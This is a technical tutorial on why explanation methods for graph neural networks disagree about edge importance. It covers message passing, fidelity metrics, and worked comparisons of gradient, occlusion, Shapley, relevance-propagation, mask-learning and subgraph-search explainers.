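# Why explanation methods for graph neural networks disagree about which edges matter, and how to decide which to trust

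## What a graph neural network computes and what an edge score means

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as its input, which is a set of nodes and the edges that join some pairs of them. People use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, sort documents by topic and flag fraudulent payments. A GNN's output does not show which edges it depended on, so researchers have written explanation methods, or explainers, which give each edge a number, called an edge attribution, for how much it contributed to one prediction. Different explainers often give quite different numbers for the same prediction. To understand what these differences could mean, we first need to know what the network does with an edge.

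In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Each node has features, a list of numbers that records properties such as which element the atom is. The usual task for molecules is graph classification, where the model gives the whole molecule one label, such as "causes mutations" or "does not". In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Cora, a standard citation dataset used in the tests in *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022), has 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links, with 1,433 word features per paper and seven classes. The task on Cora is node classification, where the model gives each paper its own label. In both tasks, an explainer should pick out the edges that led the model to its label, which are bonds in a molecule and citations in Cora.

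### One layer of message passing

A GNN keeps a list of numbers for every node, the node's state, which starts out as its features. Each layer of the network then updates all the states at once. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, the paper that introduced one of the earliest explainers for GNNs, break the update into three steps: the layer computes a message from each neighbour, combines the messages that arrive at a node, and merges the result with the node's old state. Slightly simplified from the form that Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, use, the update of node $v$ is

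$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \phi\Big(h_v,\ \sum_{u \to v} c_{uv}\,\psi(h_u)\Big)$$

Here $h_v$ is the state of node $v$, $\psi$ turns a neighbour's state into a message, $c_{uv}$ is the weight on the message from $u$ to $v$, and $\phi$ produces the new state. Common designs differ mostly in $c_{uv}$.

The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, sets every weight to 1 and simply adds the neighbours up:

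$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \text{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u \to v} h_u\Big)$$

The MLP is a small ordinary neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a single number, fixed or learned. Xu and colleagues chose a sum because an average loses information. For example, a node with two identical neighbours and a node with three get the same average but different sums. Other researchers have since designed networks that can tell more graphs apart, but according to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), none has replaced the plain sum in routine use.

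The graph convolutional network (GCN) scales each message by how many edges the two nodes have:

$$c_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\,\tilde d_v}}$$

where $\tilde d$ is the node's number of edges plus one, because a GCN also joins each node to itself. A message from a neighbour with many connections therefore counts for less.

The graph attention network (GAT) learns its weights. It computes a score for each neighbour from the two nodes' states, then passes the scores through a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one over the neighbours of $v$:

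$$c_{uv} = \frac{\exp(e_{uv})}{\sum_{w \to v}\exp(e_{wv})}$$

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, found that under the original scoring formula, any two nodes must rank the neighbours they share in the same order. The formula is $e_{uv} = \text{LeakyReLU}(a^\top[Wh_v \,\Vert\, Wh_u])$, where $W$ and $a$ are learned, $\Vert$ joins two lists end to end, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers and preserves order. The input to LeakyReLU is the sum of a term for the receiver and a term for the sender. The receiver's term is the same for all its neighbours, so it cannot change their order. Their fix, GATv2, applies LeakyReLU before multiplying by $a^\top$: $e_{uv} = a^\top\text{LeakyReLU}(W[h_v \,\Vert\, h_u])$. On an artificial lookup task where different nodes need different neighbours, a GAT with one set of attention weights could not fit even its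 training data, while GATv2 reached 100% accuracy.

A made-up node with three neighbours shows how much the designs differ. Suppose the neighbours have 1, 3 and 7 edges of their own, and learned attention scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Neighbour | Its number of edges | Weight in GIN | Weight in GCN | Weight in GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

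If the edge to C disappears, the weights of A and B stay at 1 in the GIN. They rise to 0.41 and 0.29 in the GCN, because the receiving node now has fewer edges, and to 0.73 and 0.27 in GATv2, because the weights must still sum to one. In the GCN and GATv2, an edge therefore affects the weights of the other edges into the same node as well as carrying a message, so "removing an edge" can mean dropping only its message or also recomputing the other weights.

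Attention weights alone are inadequate as edge attributions. Ying and colleagues objected that a layer's attention weights are the same whichever node's prediction one wants to explain, although an edge may be essential to one node's label and irrelevant to another's. A weight also gives only the share of a message that gets through, and does not show whether the message pushed the output up or down.

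After the last layer, a node classifier turns each node's state into one raw score per class, called a logit. A graph classifier first pools all the node states into one, often by adding them, and computes the logits from the pooled state. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

### Why a distant edge can matter

Suppose citations link three papers in a chain, P–Q–R, and a two-layer GNN has to label P. In the first layer, Q receives a message from R. In the second layer, P receives a message from Q, whose state now includes information from R. The citation between Q and R can therefore change the label of P, although it does not connect to P. With $k$ layers, P can receive information from papers up to $k$ steps away.

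The computation graph of a prediction records all of these messages, layer by layer. As Ying and colleagues point out, it contains everything that the GNN uses for that prediction, so an explainer needs no other information. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) defines it with a separate copy of each edge for every layer in which the edge can affect the result. The paper also treats an undirected edge as two directed edges, or arcs, one in each direction, as most software does.

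In the three-paper example, the arc from Q to P appears twice, once per layer. The arc from R to Q appears once, in the first layer. The arc from P to Q also appears once, since P's own information can travel to Q and back. The arc from Q to R does not appear at all: whatever R learns from Q comes too late to return to P. The two arcs of a single citation, Q–R, thus have completely different standing, and an explainer that gives the citation one number has to merge them somehow, as well as merging an edge's roles in different layers. (In graph classification with pooling, the model reads every node at the end, so every arc is in the computation graph.)

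### What an explainer returns

The most general output of an explainer is a signed number for each edge, positive if the edge supported the predicted class and negative if it counted against it. Other explainers return an edge mask, a set of weights from 0 to 1. Because a mask has no negative values, an edge that counted against the prediction and an edge that had no effect may both get weights near zero. A ranking keeps the order of the scores but not their size, and a subgraph shows only which edges are included. Some methods score nodes instead, and their explanation is a set of nodes and the edges among them.

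Converting one form into another takes decisions that are easy to overlook. Amara and colleagues note that if one keeps every edge whose mask value exceeds a threshold, the size of the explanation depends on the explainer, because some explainers give many edges high values and others give even their best edges less than 0.5. Keeping the top $k$ avoids this, but ten arcs can be ten different edges or five edges counted in both directions. Adding the scores of an edge's two arcs can also change the ranking. If an explainer gives +0.9 to one arc of a bond and −0.8 to the other, the first arc may rank at the top among arcs, while the bond scores 0.1 and ranks near the bottom among bonds. Some apparent disagreement between explainers could therefore come from whether they score arcs or edges, and have little to do with the model.

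Most of the methods in dispute are post-hoc explainers, which are applied from outside to a GNN that has already been trained and fixed. A self-explaining GNN instead produces an explanation as part of its prediction. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, write such a model as $f(G) = g(e(G))$, where the extractor $e$ selects a subgraph of the input $G$ and the classifier $g$ predicts from that subgraph. The paper shows that even this design need not settle which edges mattered.

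### Plausibility, faithfulness and fidelity

An explanation can be judged by its plausibility or its faithfulness. Plausibility is how well it matches an answer that people designed or annotated; the benchmark *BAGEL* (2022) defines it as closeness to human rationales. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model actually used. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) defines a faithful explanation as one that highlights all the elements truly relevant to the prediction and only those. The two criteria conflict whenever a model has learned a shortcut. If the model classifies molecules, for example, a faithful explanation will look wrong to a chemist, so an explanation that looks right to the chemist will misrepresent the model.

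Nobody can read faithfulness off a trained network directly, so researchers estimate it by changing the graph and watching the output. Let $c$ be the class that the model predicts for the intact graph $G$, let $f_c$ be the probability it gives that class, and let $R$ be the explanation, with $G \setminus R$ for what is left when $R$ is gone. Then

$$\text{Fid}^+ = f_c(G) - f_c(G \setminus R) \qquad\qquad \text{Fid}^- = f_c(G) - f_c(R)$$

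Fid+, or deletion fidelity, tests whether the explanation is necessary, and higher is better. Fid−, or sufficiency fidelity, tests whether the explanation is enough by itself, and lower is better. Papers usually report the average over many graphs.

Suppose a model gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic, and an explainer picks out four bonds. Without those bonds the probability falls to 0.30, so Fid+ is 0.60. With only those bonds it is 0.85, so Fid− is 0.05. Both scores are good, because Fid+ should be high and Fid− should be low. But the scores can conflict if the molecule contains two copies of the same harmful group, either of which is enough for the prediction, and the explainer picks only one. Keeping only that copy might give 0.88, an excellent Fid− of 0.02, while deleting it might give 0.87, a poor Fid+ of 0.03, because the other copy is still there. The reverse happens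 when the prediction depends on a ring and the explainer picks one of its bonds. Deleting that bond breaks the ring and the probability collapses, so Fid+ is good, but the bond alone can't support the prediction, so Fid− is poor. A poor score in either case doesn't mean that the explainer is wrong about what the model uses.

The size of an explanation also affects both scores. An explanation that consists of the whole graph has a perfect Fid− of zero. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020), a survey whose definitions many later papers follow, therefore recommends comparing explainers only at equal sparsity, meaning that each leaves out the same fraction of the graph. The survey also gives a second version of both scores, which counts only changes in the predicted class. This version is less sensitive. In a two-class task, if the probability of the predicted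 class falls from 0.90 to 0.55, the change is 0.35 in the first version and zero in the second.

Signs and names vary between papers, so it helps to check both. Yuan and colleagues use signed formulas, so Fid− can be negative. In their experiments, one explainer averaged −0.11 on a dataset of tweets because the model was more confident on the explanation than on the full graph. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues take absolute values, which turns −0.11 into 0.11 and makes the same explanation look worse than one that scores zero. *GInX-Eval* (2023) also takes absolute values, but it uses the true label where Yuan and colleagues use the predicted one. In *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), "fidelity" with no plus or minus means how close the prediction on the subgraph is to the prediction on the full graph. The "RDT-Fidelity" of *BAGEL* is a sufficiency score for which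 higher is better. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) uses "probability of sufficiency" and "probability of necessity" for the share of graphs that pass each test. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) adds "pertinence" and "effective compactness", adapted from metrics for tabular data. Below, Fid+ and Fid− have the signed form given above, for the class predicted on the intact graph, unless stated otherwise.

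### Several rankings and no answer key

Papers on this topic often use two datasets, BA-2Motifs and MUTAG. BA-2Motifs consists of artificial graphs, each with a randomly generated base attached to either a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle. The attached motif determines the graph's label. MUTAG consists of real molecules, labeled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium.

Each graph in BA-2Motifs contains a motif whose location is known, but Yuan and colleagues call the motif only a reasonable approximation to the right explanation, because a trained GNN may not have learned the rule that the designers had in mind. For example, a house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it, so a model could in principle separate the classes by that edge and its effect on the nodes at its ends. A faithful explanation might then be much smaller than the house.

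The situation is worse with MUTAG. Chemists know that carbon rings and NO₂ groups (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens) may lead to mutations. Suppose three explainers examine a molecule that has both. The first ranks the nitrogen–oxygen bonds highest, the second ranks the ring highest, and the third ranks the single bond joining the two highest. We can't use this chemistry to decide which ranking is correct, because it doesn't favor either of the first two, and it describes what happens in the bacterium, which the model may not have learned. Most real datasets for node and graph classification lack even this much guidance.

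## How the main methods score an edge

An explainer can score an edge by taking a derivative, by deleting the edge and rerunning the model, by tracing the output back through the layers, or by training a mask that hides as many edges as possible. The best-known methods differ in how much access to the model they need and in what they return.

| Method | How it works | What it needs from the model | What it returns |
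|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gradients | Differentiates the output with respect to each edge's weight | Derivatives | A signed score per edge |
| Occlusion | Deletes one edge at a time | Predictions | A signed score per edge |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages the gradient while the edges fade in | Derivatives | A signed score per edge |
| GNN-LRP | Passes the output backwards in shares | All weights and internal states | A signed score per walk |
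| GNNExplainer | Trains a mask for one prediction | Derivatives, and a model that accepts fractional edges | A weight from 0 to 1 per edge |
| PGExplainer | Trains one network to produce masks for many graphs | The same, plus final node states | A weight from 0 to 1 per edge |
| GraphMask | Trains a network to block messages in every layer | Derivatives, plus states and messages in every layer | An almost binary gate per edge and layer |
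| SubgraphX | Searches connected subgraphs | Predictions | A set of nodes |
| PGM-Explainer | Disturbs node features and fits a simpler model | Predictions | A small network of probabilities over nodes |
| Counterfactual explainers | Look for the fewest deletions that change the class | Predictions, at least | A set of edges |

Most of these methods appeared between 2019 and 2021, and some still serve as baselines. He and Mishne (2025) compared edge gradients, occlusion and GNNExplainer on eight real datasets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that isn't specific to graphs, still divides most of the field into Shapley values, path methods such as Integrated Gradients, gradient and backpropagation rules, and perturbation.

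### Gradients and occlusion on a node with four neighbours

Suppose a node's logit is simply the sum of what its four neighbours send: +3, +1, −2 and 0, which makes 2. There are two classes, and a positive logit favours the first. If each edge has a weight $\omega$, equal to 1 in the real graph, the logit is

$$z = 3\omega_1 + \omega_2 - 2\omega_3 + 0\,\omega_4$$

The edge gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to an edge's weight, $\partial f/\partial\omega_{ij}$, taken at the intact graph. Here the four gradients are 3, 1, −2 and 0. Occlusion instead compares the output with and without the edge:

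$$\text{Occ}(i,j) = f(G) - f(G \setminus (i,j))$$

Deleting the first edge lowers the logit from 2 to −1, a drop of 3. Deleting the other three one at a time gives drops of 1, −2 (a rise of 2) and 0. Occlusion and the gradient method agree here because the logit is linear in every edge weight. One backward pass computes all the gradients, while occlusion needs an extra run of the model for each edge.

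In a deeper network, the gradient can differ from the effect of deleting an edge, because it describes only a tiny change to an edge that stays in place. Most networks contain ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero. When such a unit is off, the gradient through it is zero, and He and Mishne point out that one then can't tell what the edge would have done if the unit had been on. They also varied each edge's weight from 1 down to 0 and recorded the sign of its gradient. The sign changed for few edges in node classification but for almost all edges in graph classification, so in graph classification the gradient at the intact graph is a poor guide to the effect of deleting an edge.

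Ying and colleagues argued in 2019 that gradients are poorly suited to graphs, because an edge is either present or absent and the gradient can be very large over a very small interval of weights. They used the gradient as a baseline, and researchers still do.

Occlusion actually deletes an edge, but only one at a time, so it doesn't measure the joint effect of two edges. In a GCN or a GATv2, deleting an edge also changes the other edges' weights, so the score combines that change with the loss of the edge's own message. Occlusion comes from 2014 work on image classifiers, and newer methods still use it. EiG-Search, published in 2024, ranks edges by a score called a linear gradient before it builds a subgraph. He and Mishne show that for single edges, with absent edges set to zero, this score is the same as occlusion.

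### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, usually the graph with every edge weight at 0, and raises all the weights together in a straight line until they reach 1. An edge's score is its average gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}(i,j) = (\omega_{ij} - \omega'_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\omega' + \alpha(\omega - \omega')\big)}{\partial \omega_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

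where $\omega'$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ records how far along the line one has come. In practice, software evaluates the gradient at a number of points and takes the mean. For the four-neighbour node the gradients never change, so the scores are again 3, 1, −2 and 0.

To see what the averaging is for, take the chain of papers P–Q–R again, with a linear two-layer network that labels P. Suppose P's logit depends only on information at R, which adds 4 if it reaches P. The information has to cross both citations, so the logit is $4\,\omega_{RQ}\,\omega_{QP}$. The gradient gives each citation a score of 4. Occlusion does too, because deleting either one blocks the information. With either method, the scores add up to 8, twice the logit. Along the path of Integrated Gradients, both weights equal $\alpha$, so the gradient for each citation is $4\alpha$, which averages to 2. The two scores now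 add up to 4. Integrated Gradients scores always sum to the difference between the output for the real graph and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

The drawback is that every score is relative to the baseline. A graph with no edges is a strange input for a model trained only on molecules or citation networks, and so are the graphs with partial-strength edges between that baseline and the real graph. Sarpong and Commey list other possible baselines, such as an average input or a sample from the training data, as well as paths that aren't straight, but none of these is neutral. For edges, zero at least has a clear meaning, that the edge is absent, which is probably why people use it.

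### The Shapley value

The Shapley value reaches a complete division by another route. It comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint gain among players. For a GNN, the players are edges or nodes, and the gain $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the players in the set $S$ are present. With $n$ players in a set $N$, the value of player $i$ is

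$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what $i$ adds when it joins the players in $S$. The fraction in front makes the sum an average over every order in which the players could join. In the chain of papers, whichever citation joins first adds nothing and the second adds 4, so each citation averages 2 over the two possible orders.

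Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* that this is the only division with four properties. The values sum to the whole gain (efficiency). Two players who always add the same amount receive the same value (symmetry). A player who never adds anything gets zero (dummy). If two games are added together, each player's values add too (linearity).

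These properties settle how to divide the gain once $v$ is fixed, but someone still has to choose $v$ by deciding what the model computes when an edge is "absent". Sarpong and Commey say this choice of value function is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. The number of sets is a more immediate problem, because an exact value for one edge among 20 requires the model's output with and without that edge for all $2^{19}$, or 524,288, subsets of the other 19 edges.

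All four methods so far return 3, 1, −2 and 0 for the four-neighbour node. That agreement depends on explaining the logit. The model turns the logit into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. If we explain that probability instead, we get four different answers:

| Edge | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
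| +3 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| −2 | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.38 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The signs still agree, but if we rank the edges by the size of their effect, occlusion puts the +1 edge second and the other three methods put the −2 edge second. Occlusion ranks the −2 edge lower because the probability is already 0.88, so deleting the evidence against the class can't raise it much. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both divide up 0.38, the difference between 0.88 and the 0.50 the model gives with no edges, but they divide it differently. Two people who run different methods on this simple node could therefore disagree about the second most important edge without either having made a mistake.

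### Relevance propagation, and how walks become edges

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's score among the units that fed into it in proportion to what each contributed. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) adapted it to GNNs as GNN-LRP in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*. GNN-LRP scores walks. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for each stage of the network, along which information can travel from the input to the output. R→Q→P is a walk, and so is Q→Q→P, because a node can also pass its state to itself.

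For a GCN, the step from node $K$ back to node $J$ along a walk is

$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j'\in J'}\lambda_{J'K}\,h_{j'}\,w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\;R_{kL\ldots}$$

Capital letters stand for nodes, and small letters stand for neurons, the individual numbers in a node's state. $R_{kL\ldots}$ is the score that has already arrived at neuron $k$, $\lambda_{JK}$ is the weight on the message from $J$ to $K$, and $h_j$ is the value of neuron $j$. The fraction is the share of neuron $k$'s input that came from neuron $j$. The adjusted weight is $w^{\wedge} = w + \gamma\max(0,w)$, where $w$ is the model's own weight and the user picks $\gamma$.

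With $\gamma = 0$, the four neighbours' scores equal their contributions of 3, 1, −2 and 0. The contributions sum to 2, so the first neighbour gets $\tfrac{3}{2}\times 2 = 3$. A larger $\gamma$ favours positive contributions. If the signs come from the model's weights, as they do when the node states are never negative, then with $\gamma = 1$ the contributions count as 6, 2, −2 and 0, and the scores become 2, 0.67, −0.67 and 0. The scores still sum to 2, but the −2 edge's score shrinks by two thirds and now ties in size with that of the +1 edge.

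Schnake and colleagues introduced $\gamma$ because the method with $\gamma = 0$ amounts to a chain of gradients multiplied by inputs, which they found noisy, especially in deep networks. They set $\gamma$ to 2 and 1 in the two layers of a GIN. Raising $\gamma$ reduces noise partly by giving less weight to evidence against the class.

The number of walks grows exponentially with depth. If every node has ten neighbours, 100,000 walks of five steps end at any one node, and the original procedure needs a separate pass through the model for each walk. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to add up the scores of all the walks inside a chosen subgraph in a single backward pass. This works because each walk's score is a product of one factor per layer, so the sum can be computed layer by layer. *Relevant Walk Search for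 Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) finds the highest-scoring individual walks in a similar way, using maxima instead of sums. At the level of whole nodes, this search is approximate because it averages over neurons.

He and Mishne replaced this average with the full matrices and tested both versions on an artificial graph, where the model had to predict how many steps separate a node from the nearest infected one. Using the full matrices recovered 99.07% of the true infection paths, compared with 91.12% for the average, and took about the same time.

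Walk scores still have to be converted to edge scores. Schnake and colleagues say that walk scores can be reassigned to nodes or edges, and there are at least three ways to do this for edges. In the chain of papers, the walk R→Q→P has a score of 4.

One way is to give each edge the total score of all walks that cross it in a given layer. The 2022 paper on subgraph attribution defines this kind of total and calls it partial-walk relevance. Each citation then gets 4, as it did from the gradient. These totals add up correctly within a layer, but adding them over two layers counts every walk twice. Another way is to split each walk's score equally among its edges, which gives each citation 2, as Integrated Gradients did. GOAt, a 2024 method, splits scores similarly, but He and Mishne show that it divides each product among all its distinct factors, so model weights and node features also get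 a share. A third way is to score an edge using only the walks that stay on its two end nodes. Both citations then get 0, because the only walk with a nonzero score visits all three papers.

The same walks can thus give one edge a score of 4, 2 or 0. Walks that stay at one node in every layer are a further problem because they contribute to the output but belong to no edge.

GNN-LRP also needs a rule written for each type of layer. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, object that attention layers take significant extra engineering, and that two networks that compute the same function can get different scores if their internals differ. The second objection is serious for someone who wants to explain the function, but less so for someone who wants to know how a particular network arrived at its output.

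### GNNExplainer

Ying and colleagues started from a different goal: find a small subgraph that by itself makes the model's prediction as certain as possible. There are far too many subgraphs to try, so GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights by gradient descent. If $A$ is the table of edges and $M$ is a table of freely adjustable numbers, the model runs on $A \odot \sigma(M)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the sigmoid keeps each weight $m_{ij} = \sigma(M_{ij})$ between 0 and 1. In the form that most software uses, the method minimises

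$$-\log P\big(c \mid A\odot\sigma(M)\big) \;+\; \alpha\sum_{ij} m_{ij} \;+\; \beta H(m)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model still gives class $c$ a high probability on the masked graph. The second charges a price $\alpha$ for every unit of edge weight. The third is the average entropy of the weights,

$$H(m) = -\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{ij}\big[m_{ij}\log m_{ij} + (1-m_{ij})\log(1-m_{ij})\big]$$

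which is largest at 0.5 and so pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. Ying and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005, ran 100 to 300 steps per explanation, and then cut off the low weights. For node classification they kept the connected piece that contained the node in question.

For the four-neighbour node, we first leave out the entropy term. Raising the weight of an edge with contribution $c_i$ lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of $(1-\sigma(z))\,c_i$ and adds a penalty at a rate of $\alpha$. An edge therefore gains weight only while $(1-\sigma(z))\,c_i$ exceeds $\alpha$.

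With $\alpha = 0.005$, the method keeps the +3 and +1 edges. When both are at full weight, the logit is 4, and increasing the +1 edge's weight still raises the log-probability at a rate of $1-\sigma(4) = 0.018$, which exceeds the size penalty of 0.005. The −2 edge goes to 0 because it hurts the prediction, and the edge with no effect goes to 0 because of the size penalty. The resulting mask is 1, 1, 0, 0. It doesn't show that one of the dropped edges was strong evidence against the class, or that the +3 edge contributed three times as much as the +1 edge.

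With $\alpha = 0.05$, the +1 edge also drops out. When only the +3 edge is left, the logit is 3, and raising the +1 edge's weight from 0 would reduce the prediction loss at a rate of $1-\sigma(3) = 0.047$, just below the penalty. The +3 edge stays because its rate is three times as high. The mask is now 1, 0, 0, 0, although the model has not changed. For penalties between 0.018 and 0.047, the best weight for the +1 edge is a fraction, such as about 0.48 at a penalty of 0.03.

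The entropy term can change this result. All weights start near 0.5, where the logit is 1 and the gain from the +1 edge is $1-\sigma(1) = 0.27$. This exceeds the size penalty of 0.05, so the edge's weight rises at first and should fall back only when the other edges have settled. But the entropy term pushes every weight above 0.5 further up. With $\beta = 1$, which He and Mishne used in one experiment, this push is strong enough to hold the +1 edge near 1, so the same node and size penalty give 1, 1, 0, 0 after all.

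Training length matters for a similar reason. In that experiment, the method ran for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.003. With the usual optimizer, Adam, each entry of $M$ can then move by roughly 0.3, which takes a weight from 0.5 to about 0.57. For a one-layer test, He and Mishne raised the rate to 0.5 to make sure the mask converged.

The loss of negative evidence has a partial remedy. If one runs the method again with the other class as the target, it keeps the −2 edge and drops the positive ones. This doubles the cost, and it works most cleanly with two classes. (Gradients can predict much of what GNNExplainer will keep, as a later section explains.)

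### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer has to start afresh for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, replaced the separate masks with one small neural network that they train on many graphs at once. For graph classification it scores an edge from the final states of the two nodes that the edge joins:

$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j])$$

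Here $z_i$ is the state of node $i$ after the last layer, and $\omega_{ij}$ is now a score of any size rather than a weight. For node classification, the network also takes as input the state of the node whose label is being explained.

During training, the method turns each score into a random edge weight,

$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

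where $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is a "temperature". When $\tau$ is close to 0, $\hat e_{ij}$ is almost always close to 0 or 1, and it comes out near 1 with probability $\sigma(\omega_{ij})$. At higher temperatures the weights are softer, which gives gradient descent something to work with. The model runs on the sampled graph, and the training adjusts the small network so that the model's output stays close to its output on the full graph. Luo and colleagues added size and entropy terms like those of GNNExplainer. They also described penalties for exceeding a fixed budget of edges and for selecting disconnected ones, but left these out of their main experiments.

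Once PGExplainer is trained, each new explanation takes one pass through its small network. Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer. That figure excludes the time spent training PGExplainer, so it saves time overall only when someone needs many explanations.

The shared network also limits what an explanation can express. If two edges in a molecule have end nodes with the same final states, they must get the same score. In graph classification, the classifier may combine distant parts of the graph after pooling, but an edge's score can't depend on information from beyond the reach of the model's layers. And since the network receives $z_i$ and $z_j$ in a fixed order, it may give the two arcs of a bond different scores.

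### GraphMask

Schlichtkrull and colleagues worked on language models that contain GNNs, and they wanted to know in which layer the model uses an edge. Their method, GraphMask, puts a gate on every message in every layer $k$:

$$\tilde m^{(k)}_{uv} = z^{(k)}_{uv}\,m^{(k)}_{uv} + \big(1-z^{(k)}_{uv}\big)\,b^{(k)}$$

If the gate $z$ is 1, the message $m$ from node $u$ to node $v$ passes unchanged. If it is 0, the method replaces the message with a fixed vector $b$, which it learns for each layer. Many edges carry no useful message but still affect the calculation because they add to the number of neighbours. Deleting such an edge would change that number and could disrupt the model's calculation, while replacing its message keeps the number the same.

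A small network sets each gate from the message and the states of its two nodes. Training minimizes the number of open gates while keeping the model's output within a set tolerance of the original. It counts open gates, whereas GNNExplainer adds up weights, and it draws gate values from a distribution that can produce exact zeros. The zeros need to be exact because a message with a gate of 0.01 could still leak information.

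Schlichtkrull and colleagues worried about what they call hindsight bias. A search that is given the prediction may find a tiny set of edges that reproduces it, even though the model arrived at it in another way. To show this, they built a task in which a central node has many neighbours along coloured edges, and the model has to predict whether one given colour, say black, is more common than another, say blue. The model has to take account of all the black and blue edges, so those edges are the correct explanation. In the results, precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the correct explanation, and recall is the share of edges in the correct explanation that a method selected.

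| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for the largest removable set | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask fitted to each example separately | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

GNNExplainer and the exhaustive search tended to keep a single black edge. One black edge outnumbers zero blue ones, so it is enough for the prediction, but it leaves out the comparison the model had to make. GraphMask did better because its network learns one rule for all examples and doesn't have access to the final prediction. F1 drops to 41.2 in the version fitted to each example, which suggests that the shared rule accounts for most of the improvement. Integrated Gradients, which needs no training, came close to GraphMask.

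For the four-neighbour node, hindsight could lead GraphMask to report that no edge matters. If we fitted both the gates and the replacement to this node alone, a replacement worth 0.5 would reproduce the logit of 2 with all four gates closed.

Separate gates for each layer can show in which layers an edge matters, which a single score per edge hides. In a three-layer question-answering model, one type of edge made up 73.5% of the graph. GraphMask kept some of these edges in the first layer and none in the later two. Ranking the edges overall requires merging the layers again, and because the gates end up close to 0 or 1, they give little indication of which edges with open gates matter most. For their 2025 comparison, He and Mishne built a layer-by-layer version of GNNExplainer that is close to GraphMask without the shared rule.

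### SubgraphX

Yuan and colleagues argued that important edges don't necessarily form an important subgraph, and that people find connected subgraphs easier to understand. SubgraphX therefore scores whole connected subgraphs. It treats the subgraph as one player and each node outside it as a separate player, then computes the subgraph's Shapley value in that game.

Two shortcuts reduce the computation. In a model with $L$ layers, the subgraph interacts mostly with nodes up to $L$ steps away, so the method leaves out all the others. It then draws random sets of the nodes it kept and averages what the subgraph adds to each set. Leaving out distant nodes is safer for node classification than for graph classification, where distant parts of the graph can still interact after pooling.

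To decide which subgraphs to score, the method uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. The search starts from the full graph and prunes nodes until a small enough piece is left. At each step it chooses the pruning action $a$ with the largest value of

$$Q(a) + \lambda\,R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1 + C(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average score of the final pieces that the action has led to so far, $R(a)$ is the Shapley value of the subgraph right after the action, and $C(a)$ counts how often the search has taken it. The parameter $\lambda$ balances actions that have scored well against actions that the search has rarely tried. After a fixed number of rounds, the method returns the highest-scoring small piece it has reached.

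On the four-neighbour node, SubgraphX limited to two neighbours would return the +3 and +1 neighbours, which together add 4 to the logit. It would again leave out the −2 neighbour. A Shapley value can be negative, but SubgraphX searches for the highest score, so it never returns a subgraph with a negative score.

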